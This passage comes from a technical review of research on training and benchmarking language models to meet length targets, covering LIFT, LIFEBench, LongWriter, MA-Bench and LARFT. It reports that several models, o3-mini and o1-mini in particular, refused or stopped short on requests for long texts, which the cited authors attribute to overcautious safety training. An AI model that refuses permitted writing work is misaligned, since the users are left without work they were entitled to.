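Supervised fine-tuning on answers paired with length instructions was much less effective. It left Llama-2-70B with a violation rate of 46.7% and raised the chat version's from 28.2% to 50.5%. This training includes no bad answers, so only the preference pairs showed the model that a longer answer would have been wrong.

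### Ordinary prompts and the length-controlled win rate

Yuan and colleagues conclude that learning to obey length limits didn't make the model worse at prompts without them, but their results on the original AlpacaEval are more mixed.

| Starting model | Win rate, DPO → LIFT | Length-controlled win rate, DPO → LIFT | Average words, DPO → LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B base | 8.6% → 9.9% | 13.1% → 15.4% | 211 → 220 |
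| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 12.6% → 12.9% | 23.3% → 20.5% | 218 → 242 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 7.8% → 7.2% | 13.9% → 15.7% | 188 → 158 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.8% → 22.7% | 26.3% → 26.5% | 308 → 285 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's plain win rate fell by 3.1 points. It had been 22.6% before either kind of training, so LIFT erased the entire gain from ordinary DPO. The length-controlled rate suggests that the answers were shorter, not worse. For the Chat model, the length-controlled rate fell instead. In the 2025 text, the team discusses only the measure that rose for each of the last three models, although the full results are in an appendix.

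How reassuring this is depends on the length-controlled win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, designed it to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They model the judge's probability of preferring model $m$ to baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ as

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\big(\Delta_x / s\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

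The first term is one model's general advantage over the other. In the middle term, $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The last term accounts for the prompt's difficulty, $\gamma_x$. After fitting the formula to the judge's decisions, the researchers remove the middle term and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

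This correction raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and one based on votes by human users from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected win rates were still somewhat sensitive to length. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it.

With LIFT, Yuan and colleagues could request any length, so they ran the same experiment with finer control. They changed only the length requested from the LIFT-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29%. At the best length, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a stronger commercial model.

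Part of this movement in the score may reflect real differences in quality. A very short answer to a broad question leaves out useful material, and a fair judge should mark it down. The regression can't recover that material, because it uses only the answers the model wrote. So the experiment doesn't prove that the judge's length bias remained after the correction, but it does undermine the idea of a single quality score independent of length. It also weakens the team's defence of LIFT, because if the score can move by six points with the requested length, a change from 26.3% to 26.5% is poor evidence that Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost nothing on ordinary prompts.

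In a follow-up on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Cai and colleagues extended LIFT to minimum lengths and found clearer signs that the training can worsen responses to prompts without length limits. On such prompts, they compared each trained model with the model it started from. The extended LIFT had a lower win rate than ordinary DPO in three of four cases, for example 40.2% against 46.3% for the Llama base model. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the win rate was 47.9% with the extended LIFT and 42.5% with ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO also lost to the starting model in all four cases, so the setup was already unfavourable without LIFT.

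Their tests of reward models suggest a reason for this drawback. During training on LIFT-style pairs, the models quickly got better at recognising which answer met the limit, but their accuracy at judging quality improved at first and then declined. Reversed pairs may contribute to this decline, since each one teaches the model to prefer an answer that a human ranked lower.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the answer fixed and comparing prompts. In the running example, the 180-word answer should score higher under the plain question than under the same question with a 150-word limit. The 120-word answer should score higher with the limit than without it. Because the answer is the same on both sides of each comparison, its quality can't account for the preference. Both kinds of comparison are necessary, because with only the first, the reward model gave lower scores whenever a prompt contained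 a limit, even if the answer met it. With both, the DPO-trained models won 44.6% to 64.3% of comparisons with their starting models, more than either ordinary DPO or the extended LIFT in every case.

### Other wordings, longer limits and newer models

The main LIFT experiments used only upper limits, always worded the same way. Most of the training limits were between 50 and 300 words. For the 2025 version, the team also trained a model on minimum limits, with similar success, and tested the original method on IFEval, whose prompts state limits in more varied language.

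IFEval has only 22 prompts that set a maximum number of words and 22 that set a maximum number of sentences, so the results are rough. The Llama-3-8B base model broke 63.6% of the word limits after ordinary DPO and 16.7% after LIFT. Its violations of sentence limits fell from 48.5% to 22.7%, even though LIFT had trained it only on word limits. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, violations of word limits fell less, from 31.8% to 25.8%. After LIFT, the same model broke only 3.1% of the limits in AlpacaEval-LI, which words them as in training. The two tests also differ in their tasks and limits, but the AlpacaEval-LI result clearly overstates how well the model follows word limits in general.

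More recently, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested much longer texts in *MA-Bench*. They asked 20 models to write military planning briefs of no more than 3,000 words, and warned them in the prompt that graders would not see anything beyond that. In the main condition, 289 of 660 briefs (44%) were too long. The differences between models were even wider than in 2024. GPT-6 Astra stayed within the limit in all 50 of its briefs, Claude Opus 5 exceeded it in 27 of 30, and Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it every time, with an average of 5,239 words. More reasoning didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also exceeded the limit in all 30 briefs at the high setting.

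Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set out to measure planning, and their prompt also demands twelve sections and thorough detail, which makes it harder to stay within the limit. The penalty for going over was also lighter than in AlpacaEval-LI, since a model lost only the excess text and not the whole comparison. Muse Spark 1.3 exceeded the limit in 23 of its 30 briefs and still had the highest score.

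## Length targets from 16 to 8,192 words (LIFEBench)

Most of LIFT's training limits were between 50 and 300 words, and MA-Bench had a single limit of 3,000. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range. It gave 26 models ten target lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words, and measured how far each answer was from its target.

LIFEBench starts from 360 requests, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 questions, 120 creative tasks such as continuing a script, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long texts to summarise. It combines every request with every target length and with three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), which makes 10,800 prompts. Targets for the Chinese requests are in characters rather than words.

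Some of these length targets fit their tasks poorly. Sixteen words are very few for explaining how to use Git effectively, and an 8,192-word summary of a 10,000-word text shortens it by less than a fifth. LIFEBench leaves out tasks such as translation, where the input largely fixes the length of the answer, but few requests suit all ten targets equally well.

### How LIFEBench scores a miss

The first measure is the length deviation, which is the error relative to the target:

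$$\text{LD} = \frac{L_{\text{output}} - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

For a target of 1,000 words, an answer of 800 words has a deviation of −20% and one of 1,200 words has a deviation of +20%. The two average to zero, as if the model had hit the target both times. A single 2,000-word answer to a 16-word request has a deviation of 12,400%, enough to swamp an average. The team therefore converts each deviation into a length score between 0 and 100. For exact targets, it is

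$$\text{LS} = \begin{cases} 100 \times e^{5 \cdot \text{LD}} & \text{if } \text{LD} < 0 \\ 100 \times e^{-2 \cdot \text{LD}} & \text{if } \text{LD} \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

The 800-word answer scores $100 \times e^{-1} \approx 37$, and the 1,200-word answer scores $100 \times e^{-0.4} \approx 67$. For "at most" instructions, answers within the limit score 100, and longer ones follow the second line of the formula. For "at least" instructions, answers that reach the minimum score 100, and shorter ones follow the first line.

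| Words written, target 1,000 | Equal to | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 | 100 | 8 |
| 800 | 37 | 100 | 37 |
| 950 | 78 | 100 | 78 |
| 1,050 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 1,200 | 67 | 67 | 100 |
| 1,500 | 37 | 37 | 100 |

An answer that is 20% too short thus scores the same as one that is 50% too long. Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that a user can delete extra text but has to write missing text. That is reasonable for a first draft, but cutting 1,200 words to 1,000 still takes some editing, because deleting the last 200 words would remove the ending. If a program passes the answer straight into a form with a fixed limit, nobody can edit it first.

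Lenient scoring of long answers is harder to defend for "at most" limits, because the user has ruled out extra text. A 1,200-word answer to "at most 1,000 words" would automatically lose its comparison in AlpacaEval-LI, but it scores 67 in LIFEBench. The asymmetry also affects comparisons between the kinds of limit, since an answer loses 33 points for missing "at most" by 20% and 63 for missing "at least" by the same margin.

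The constants are also somewhat uncertain, because the appendix gives a score of 22.3 for an answer that is 50% too long, which would follow from a constant of 3 instead of the stated 2.

The word counter counts every unbroken run of letters, digits and apostrophes as a word. In the earlier example, "The state-of-the-art model didn't pass – it scored 3.5", it counts 12 words instead of eight. Such differences matter less with a gradual score than with a pass-or-fail check, except at the shortest targets, where one extra word on a 16-word target lowers the score by 12 points.

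### Results for 26 models

On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. An answer to a 1,000-word request would score 60 if it were about 900 or about 1,255 words long. The best model was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The table shows its scores and those of three other well-known models.

| Exact target | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Average of all ten |
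|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |

No model scored above 40 at both of the two longest targets. GPT-4o did fairly well up to 1,024 words, but its answers got little longer beyond that. When asked for 8,192 words, it wrote about 1,150. At that target, 15 models averaged no more than 4,096 words, and seven of those averaged no more than 2,048.

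Some models could not reach the longest target in English. Nine of the 26 had an output cap of 8,192 tokens, which LIFEBench treated as enough for 8,192 words. By the usual rule of thumb, it is enough for only about 6,100 English words, and an answer of that length scores at most about 29. The cap probably limited Qwen3-235B in thinking mode, whose English answers averaged 28% below the target, but it doesn't explain most of the failures. DeepSeek-V3 had the same cap but averaged 80% below the target in English, and GPT-4o had a cap twice as large.

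"At most" was far easier. Nineteen models averaged above 90 on it, compared with six on "at least". But a model can satisfy a generous maximum without controlling its length. When the team raised the limit to 16,384 words, GPT-4o used about 4% of it and scored 100. Only the short maximums are much of a test of length control, and some models did poorly on them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 52.8 on "at most 16 words".

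For long targets, the "at least" prompts are more informative because they show whether a model can write that much. At 8,192 words, o3-mini scored 76.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.5 and GPT-4o 1.9. So o3-mini could often write close to 8,000 words, and its score of 16.7 when asked for exactly 8,192 must have a cause other than an inability to write at that length.

Zhang and colleagues also asked models for at least 32,768 words, or fewer where a model's token cap was lower. Even counting only the longest tenth of each model's answers, just seven models consistently reached the target. They conclude that models fall short of the maximum output lengths their vendors claim. But those maximums limit how much the system will return, and vendors don't necessarily mean that the model will write that much on request.

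Stronger models tended to get higher length scores. The correlation between length scores and ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, reached 0.78 for hard prompts. There were large exceptions, such as DeepSeek-R1, which had a higher overall rating than o3-mini but an average length score of only 47.7.

To see whether models met long targets by padding, the team had GPT-4o grade part of the English answers for quality while ignoring their length. Quality peaked at around 512 or 1,024 words for most models and usually fell by less than one point out of ten after that. An LLM judge's preference for long answers could hide some padding. The team also inspected outputs of more than 8,192 words from several open models, and these often consisted of meaningless repetition.

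### Tasks, inputs, languages and formats

On exact targets, 19 of the 26 models scored lowest on summarisation, and 14 scored highest on creative writing. Summaries did worst at short targets, probably because it is hard to fit the main points of a text of at least 10,000 words into 16 or 32.

The long inputs may also have made summarisation harder. To test this, the team cut 16 of the texts to three lengths (under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000 and over 5,000) and had the models continue them. Scores fell markedly with longer inputs for 21 models, by up to 13.6 points. Yet in the appendix, the team interprets the same experiment as evidence that longer inputs help models write longer outputs. Both could be true if a long input lowers scores at short targets and raises them at long ones, but this is difficult to tell from only 16 texts.

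The findings on language are also inconsistent. According to the main text, nearly all models did worse in Chinese, but according to the appendix, neither language was consistently better. The clearer pattern is that most models wrote more in Chinese. At a target of 128, GPT-4o's English answers were 2% too short on average and its Chinese answers 34% too long. One possible reason is that many Chinese words have two characters, so a model that tracks length in words will overshoot a target set in characters.

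LIFEBench also tested a second constraint, asking for answers in Markdown, HTML or LaTeX. Scores usually fell, even though the word count excluded the markup. At 128 words, Markdown lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 62.8 to 50.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash in thinking mode was an exception at medium lengths, with its score rising from 30.0 to 56.6 at 512 words. Perhaps the headings and lists helped it to plan, but its unusually low starting score also left plenty of room for improvement.

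### Miscounting, refusing and stopping early

To investigate why models miss length targets, Zhang and colleagues had them end each answer with its word count. Most models wrote too much for short targets and too little for long ones, and the counts they reported were closer to the target than the real counts were. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave roughly the requested number even when its answer was far from that length.

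Many models therefore seem to lack an accurate count of how much they have written, which later training methods try to fix. The models with more accurate counts also had better length scores, but that doesn't prove that miscounting causes models to miss length targets. A model may stop for some other reason and then copy the target from the prompt as its count.

A second experiment makes it less likely that poor counting is the whole explanation. The team asked models to insert a marker after every 100 words, and most placed their markers at roughly the right intervals when the target was short or moderate. At longer targets, some models spaced them unevenly. The gaps in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers ranged from 50 to 800 words, but o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode kept to the interval throughout. A model that can place markers this regularly could in principle reach 8,192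 words by counting them.

LIFEBench used a list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "exceeds the capacity", to detect responses in which a model declined to write the full length. It separated short refusals from responses in which the model said it would fall short and then gave an outline or a first part. Such responses were rare for targets up to 1,024 words, but at 8,192 words they made up more than 10% of responses on average and nearly half for o1-mini and o3-mini. Most of o3-mini's were outright refusals, which explains much of the gap between its score of 16.7 on "equal to 8,192 words" and its 76.2 on "at least 8,192 words".

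The phrase list is crude. It would count a long story in which a character says "I'm sorry" as a partial refusal, and it misses models that stop early without comment. A few of the refusals were also sensible. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet objected to one request because 8,192 words was far too long for a summary of the given text.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's safety training made its models too likely to refuse long requests, but they have no direct evidence. This tendency conflicts with OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec.

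Reasoning lets a model count the words in a draft before it answers. In one example with a 16-word target, Claude 3.7 Sonnet numbered the words of several drafts, using 466 words of reasoning, and answered in exactly 16. For a 1,024-word story, it wrote 5,910 words of reasoning and then a story of 1,088 words. For an 8,192-word story, it drafted the whole story in its reasoning and estimated the length at about 8,200 words, but its final answer was 8,961 words.

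These examples show how reasoning can help, but it didn't always do so. LIFEBench includes six pairs of related models, one with reasoning and one without. On exact targets, the reasoning model scored 0.2 to 5.9 points higher in four pairs. In the other two, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.4 points lower with reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 scored 6.6 points lower than V3.

### Does the shortfall come from pre-training?

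A model could fall short at 8,192 words because it never learned to write long texts in pre-training, or because later training taught it to answer briefly. To separate these two causes, Zhang and colleagues tested four base models, which had been pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions. They showed the models what to do with examples in the prompt and asked for exactly 8,192 words.

| Base model | Average words, target 8,192 | Full and partial refusals |
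|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,090 | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,077 | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 913 | 11.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 567 | 21.0% |

LIFEBench concludes that short answers and refusals originate mainly in pre-training, perhaps because the data contains too few long texts, and that later training can make them worse. The refusals support this to some extent, since these base models had had no safety training. The short answers are weaker evidence, because a base model continues the pattern in its prompt and would tend to write something short if the examples there were short.

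In another experiment from the same appendix, however, models scored much higher when they worked from an outline. The researchers wrote outlines resembling a book's table of contents for the creative tasks, let four instruction-trained models refine them, and then had the models write the texts. When asked for exactly 8,192 words, GPT-4o mini scored 71.9, Gemini 2.0 Flash 66.6, Doubao 1.5 Pro 72.0 and DeepSeek-V3 76.4. Without an outline, the same models had scored between 1.7 and 12.3.

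The earlier scores cover all four kinds of task, so the comparison isn't exact, but that difference can hardly explain gains of 57 points or more. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 came within 9% of the target on average despite their 8,192-token caps, which suggests that the models wrote the texts in several calls. Nobody retrained the models. They could already write coherent text section by section, but they seem to have lacked a plan or anything prompting them to continue.

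### LongWriter and the longest examples in SFT

In *LongWriter* (2025; preprint 2024), Bai, Zhang and colleagues observed that models able to read 100,000 tokens had trouble writing more than about 2,000 words. They attribute this to SFT because, in controlled experiments, the examples a model had seen during SFT limited the length it could effectively write.

This is probably because SFT trains a model to stop where its examples stop. If no example is longer than 2,000 words, the model has not been trained to keep the end marker unlikely past that point, as an 8,000-word answer requires. Results from LIFEBench hint at this. In several models, the probability of the end marker fell as the requested length rose, but this pattern often did not hold at very long targets.

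Bai and colleagues addressed this problem by training models on longer examples. They built AgentWrite, which divides a long writing task into smaller ones that an existing model completes in turn, producing coherent texts of more than 20,000 words. They used it to create 6,000 SFT examples with outputs of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Models trained with this data could write more than 10,000 words in a single answer. The team concludes that the models already had the potential to write at this length and lacked only the training examples.

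LIFEBench includes two LongWriter models, which score much better at the longest targets than the ordinary chat models from the same families.

| Exact target | 16 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.0 | 55.4 | 68.3 | 32.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 38.1 |
| LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B | 21.1 | 42.7 | 54.2 | 20.5 | 31.2 | 26.1 | 31.9 |
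| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 52.6 | 35.6 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 35.2 |
| LongWriter-GLM4-9B | 35.6 | 37.2 | 52.3 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 33.7 | 37.4 |

The gains of 22 and 32 points at 8,192 words are good evidence that post-training matters a great deal, whatever pre-training contributes. But the Llama version lost so much at shorter targets that its average fell. When asked for 1,024 words in English, it wrote more than twice that many on average. The long examples evidently taught the models to write more, but were much less reliable at teaching them to write the requested number of words. The models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training, so the long examples may not account for the whole difference.

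A model can also write a long text without completing the task. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could follow instructions throughout a text of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The tasks include writing a diary with an entry for every week of a year and describing a 100-floor skyscraper. Each prompt adds requirements for particular places in the text, such as an aerial gym on floor 34, shops on floors 1 to 9, or a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th.

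The main score multiplies the share of parts the model wrote (weeks or floors, for example) by the share of the added requirements it met. Four of the models had the following results on the 16,000-token version.

| Model | Parts written | Requirements met | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% | 33.4% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 24.4% | 15.3% |
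| LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B | 46.0% | 14.2% | 6.5% |

Among nearly complete answers, LongWriter's were the longest of any model's, averaging 11,036 words against 8,804 for Llama-3.1-8B. But LongWriter often failed to finish. Its low score is largely due to the missing parts, because in the parts it did write, it met 32.6% of the requirements that applied, compared with 23.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o often wrote a few sample entries instead of the full text, similar to the partial refusals in LIFEBench.

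Models followed the requirements less and less as the text went on, with a clear decline after about 4,000 tokens. Recurring requirements, such as an event every four weeks, were the hardest. About 45% of the long outputs were noticeably repetitive. Wu and colleagues suggest that these problems arise partly because most examples in instruction data have fewer than 200 tokens, but they didn't test this by training a model on longer ones.

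Reinforcement learning could in principle get past the limits of the examples, because it rewards text that the model writes itself. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B this way and report that it outperformed SFT methods and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B on two tests of long writing, WritingBench and Arena-Write. These tests measure writing quality, so the results don't show whether the model hits a stated length. Reinforcement learning also can't reward a model for writing 8,000 words if the model never does so during training.

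### Word counts of frontier models in 2026

All the models in LIFEBench date from 2025 or earlier. The word counts that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published for MA-Bench give at least a partial update for newer models. Seven of the 20 models in MA-Bench always stayed within its stated limit of 3,000 words, and neither size nor developer predicts which ones did.

| Model | Average words | Range | Briefs over 3,000 words |
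|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846–7,069 | 27 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 1,482–2,668 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,034 | 2,503–3,517 | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 | 2,111–2,826 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,701 | 2,255–8,141 | 23 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2,435 | 1,444–3,898 | 4 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 4,326–6,940 | 30 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 1,638–2,569 | 0 of 50 |

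GPT-5.6 Luna broke the limit in more than half of its briefs, while the other GPT-5.6 model never did, although their planning scores were nearly the same. Luna's longest brief was only 17% over the limit. On LIFEBench's scale for "at most" limits, a brief of that length would score 71, while one as long as Gemini 3.8 Flash's average would score 22.

GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent in length. Its 50 briefs all had between 2,146 and 2,504 words, even though the source documents varied from about 36,000 to 243,000 characters. This kept every brief under the 3,000-word maximum, but left more than 600 words unused on average in a task that required thorough detail. The same lengths would score poorly against an exact target. In LIFEBench, writing 2,333 words instead of 3,000 would score 33.

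When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the limit, GPT-6 Astra's briefs grew to an average of 7,084 words, and GPT-5.4's to 5,898. The 2,000-word ceiling that Bai and colleagues described in 2024 doesn't apply to these models. But that prompt included no target length, so it is unclear how close the models would come to 7,000 words if a user asked for exactly that many.

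## Training a model to count its own words (LARFT)

Many models in LIFEBench reported word counts that were closer to the target than their answers' real lengths were. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) attribute missed length targets mainly to this weakness, which they describe as the lack of an internal representation of length. Their method, length-aware reinforcement fine-tuning, rewards a model for hitting the stated length and also trains it to count the words in its own answers. Zhang was also the lead author of LIFEBench.

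### The length reward and the counting task

For an answer of $L$ words and a target of $c$ words, the reward is

$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right)$$

This is the length-only reward of Singhal and colleagues, except that the prompt sets the target and the reward can't fall below zero. For a target of 200 words, it gives the following values.

| Words written | 100 | 180 | 200 | 220 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 |
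|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages. Suppose the model writes four answers of 120, 180, 220 and 500 words. The rewards are 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so the advantages are 0, +0.82, +0.82 and −1.63. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |\tau_i|} \sum_i \sum_t \min\Big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\Big)$$

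where $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives to token $t$ of that answer, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The clipping removes any benefit from pushing this ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, which keeps each update small.

Zhang and colleagues see two problems with using this signal alone. It applies to every token of the answer, so the model can't easily separate length from content. It also depends on how the other answers in the group score. If the four answers have 300, 420, 450 and 500 words, only the 300-word answer earns any reward, and its advantage is +1.73. That answer is 50% too long, but it gets about twice the boost that the 180-word answer got in the better group.

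The counting task reuses the same answers. The training program appends an instruction to count the words in the text, and the model learns to reply with the verifier's count. The 500-word answer, which failed completely under the length reward, becomes a valid example with the label 500. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct count, computed only on the tokens of that count. The team could instead have changed the target in the original prompt to 500, but that would have trained the model on the answer's content as well as its length.

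The two losses are added with a weight $\lambda_t$ that fades over the $T$ steps of training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{count}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{2}\left[1 + \cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right]$$

By default, the weight falls from $\lambda_{\max} = 0.01$ at the start of training to 0.005 halfway through and 0 at the end. Counting therefore matters most early on, and the last steps train almost entirely on meeting the length target.

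The training set has 8,732 prompts in English and Chinese, with targets from 10 to 4,000 words. About 64% of the targets are 500 words or fewer, and no prompt contains "at most" or "at least". The team started from 1.5 million prompts with answers by DeepSeek-R1 and removed tasks such as mathematics, code and poetry. A language model then rewrote each remaining prompt so that its target was the exact length of the existing answer.

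### Results against other training methods

Zhang and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared LARFT with SFT on the same data, GRPO without the counting task, and two older methods based on SFT. *Ruler* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds special tokens that stand for ranges of length. *PositionID* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) marks the position of each unit of text, which gives the model a running count. The table shows how far answers on LIFEBench were, on average, from their target lengths, excluding the benchmark's longest targets.

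| Average deviation from target | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.8% | 31.0% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| SFT | 65.6% | 60.1% | 61.9% | 45.0% |
| PositionID | 65.0% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 54.0% |
| Ruler | 62.2% | 57.2% | 62.1% | 54.7% |
| GRPO | 30.7% | 17.2% | 22.3% | 19.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 32.5% | 21.4% | 20.4% | 21.4% |
| LARFT | 20.0% | 10.8% | 18.0% | 12.7% |

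Plain GRPO produced most of the improvement in three of the four models, and the counting task added a useful amount in all four. On shorter texts, the difference between GRPO and LARFT was small. On Lenctrl-Bench, where targets are mostly under 500 words, Qwen2.5-7B missed the target by an average of 24.0 words before training, 9.0 after GRPO and 7.0 after LARFT. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with GRPO alone.

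The paper's average gains are harder to interpret. It reports a gain of 20.92 points over the untrained models (20.60 in another passage) and 4.59 points over plain GRPO. The 20.92 figure can be reproduced from the results tables only by averaging three different measures: a gain of 27.4 points in length score on LIFEBench, a gain of 22.7 points on a test of long writing, and a fall of 12.7 words in the average error on Lenctrl-Bench. The 4.59 figure likewise averages gains of 9.5 and 2.2 points with a 2.1-word fall in error.

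LARFT's length scores also differ from those in the original LIFEBench. In 26 of the 28 rows of results, the score equals $100 \times e^{-2 \cdot \text{LD}}$, where LD is the average deviation. The original benchmark scores each answer separately and penalises answers that are too short more heavily, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

SFT made all four models worse on LIFEBench, even though every training example had exactly the requested length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long examples dominate the loss. They also point to the lack of bad answers in the training data, a weakness shared by Yuan and colleagues' SFT experiment. Their results for the two older methods deserve some caution, because both original papers report better length control. Lenctrl-Bench comes from *PositionID*, yet in this comparison the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's error on that benchmark from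 24 to 53 words. The new training data may not suit these methods.

LARFT lowered scores on four general tests by an average of 1.45 points, but unevenly. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.5% to 74.5% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and from 85.9% to 81.4% on IFEval. The paper's text gives 2.02 points as the largest drop on the tests of knowledge and reasoning, but these include GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B lost 8 points. Plain GRPO lowered the same model's scores by 8.3 points on GSM8K and 12.5 on IFEval. These losses therefore probably come from reinforcement learning on length, and the counting task seems to have limited them on IFEval.

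The ablations, all on Qwen2.5-7B, suggest that fading the weight during training matters more than its exact size. The length score on LIFEBench was 80.6 with the default $\lambda_{\max}$, 79.3 with five times the default and 75.7 with half of it. A constant weight scored 73.4, not far above plain GRPO at 70.9. The paper gives one score per setting, so some of these differences may be noise.

In another experiment, the team first trained each model on the counting task alone, which hardly changed how well it hit length targets. The length score of Llama-3.2-3B went from 40.9 to 40.7, and that of Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. But the counting practice made later training with GRPO more effective. These models ended up 3.93 points ahead of models trained with GRPO alone, though still 2.95 points behind those trained with LARFT.

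It is less clear that counting is the reason. Under plain GRPO, the model's outputs quickly became less varied, which can stop it from finding better answers. LARFT slowed this loss of variety, but an unrelated supervised task might do the same. Training on deliberately wrong counts would be a good control, but the paper doesn't include it.

### Is the count missing or unused?

A model that misses its length target may have no count of its words, a count that doesn't affect when it stops, or a count that does affect when it stops but is too imprecise for the task. Researchers can look for a count with a probe, a simple regression that predicts a quantity from the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer). If the model has no count, the probe should fail on the answers that miss their targets. If the model has a count but doesn't use it, the probe should succeed on those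 answers, and changing the count inside the model should not change where it stops.

The results of a probe in the LARFT paper don't fit very well with the claim that models lack a representation of length. Zhang and colleagues had versions of Qwen2.5-7B answer 100 prompts with targets of 128 to 512 words, then predicted the length of each answer from the activations at its first and last tokens. The prediction from the first token worked only from about the tenth layer on, while the prediction from the last token already worked well at the second layer. The team concludes that a running count is a basic feature of the early layers.

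LARFT had the highest correlations at both positions, but this doesn't prove that it improved the model's count of its own words. The prompt includes the target length, so a probe could be detecting the requested number, which predicts the real length best for the model that follows instructions best. Comparing answers of different lengths to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

Researchers have also found length information in models that never had such training. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied one-sentence summaries by Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models. In Llama-2-7B, a probe on the second layer explained at least 95% of the variation in how many tokens the model had written so far. They then multiplied the most informative units by a constant. When prompts stated the lengths in detail, positive constants made the summaries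 shorter and negative ones made them longer. With vaguer prompts, positive constants didn't shorten them. So the count seems to affect where the model stops, at least in very short texts.

The most detailed evidence comes from a related task, breaking lines in text of a fixed width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits. A linear probe after the first layer explained 98.5% of the variation in the character count. Attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions, compare this count with the line width to estimate how much room remains.

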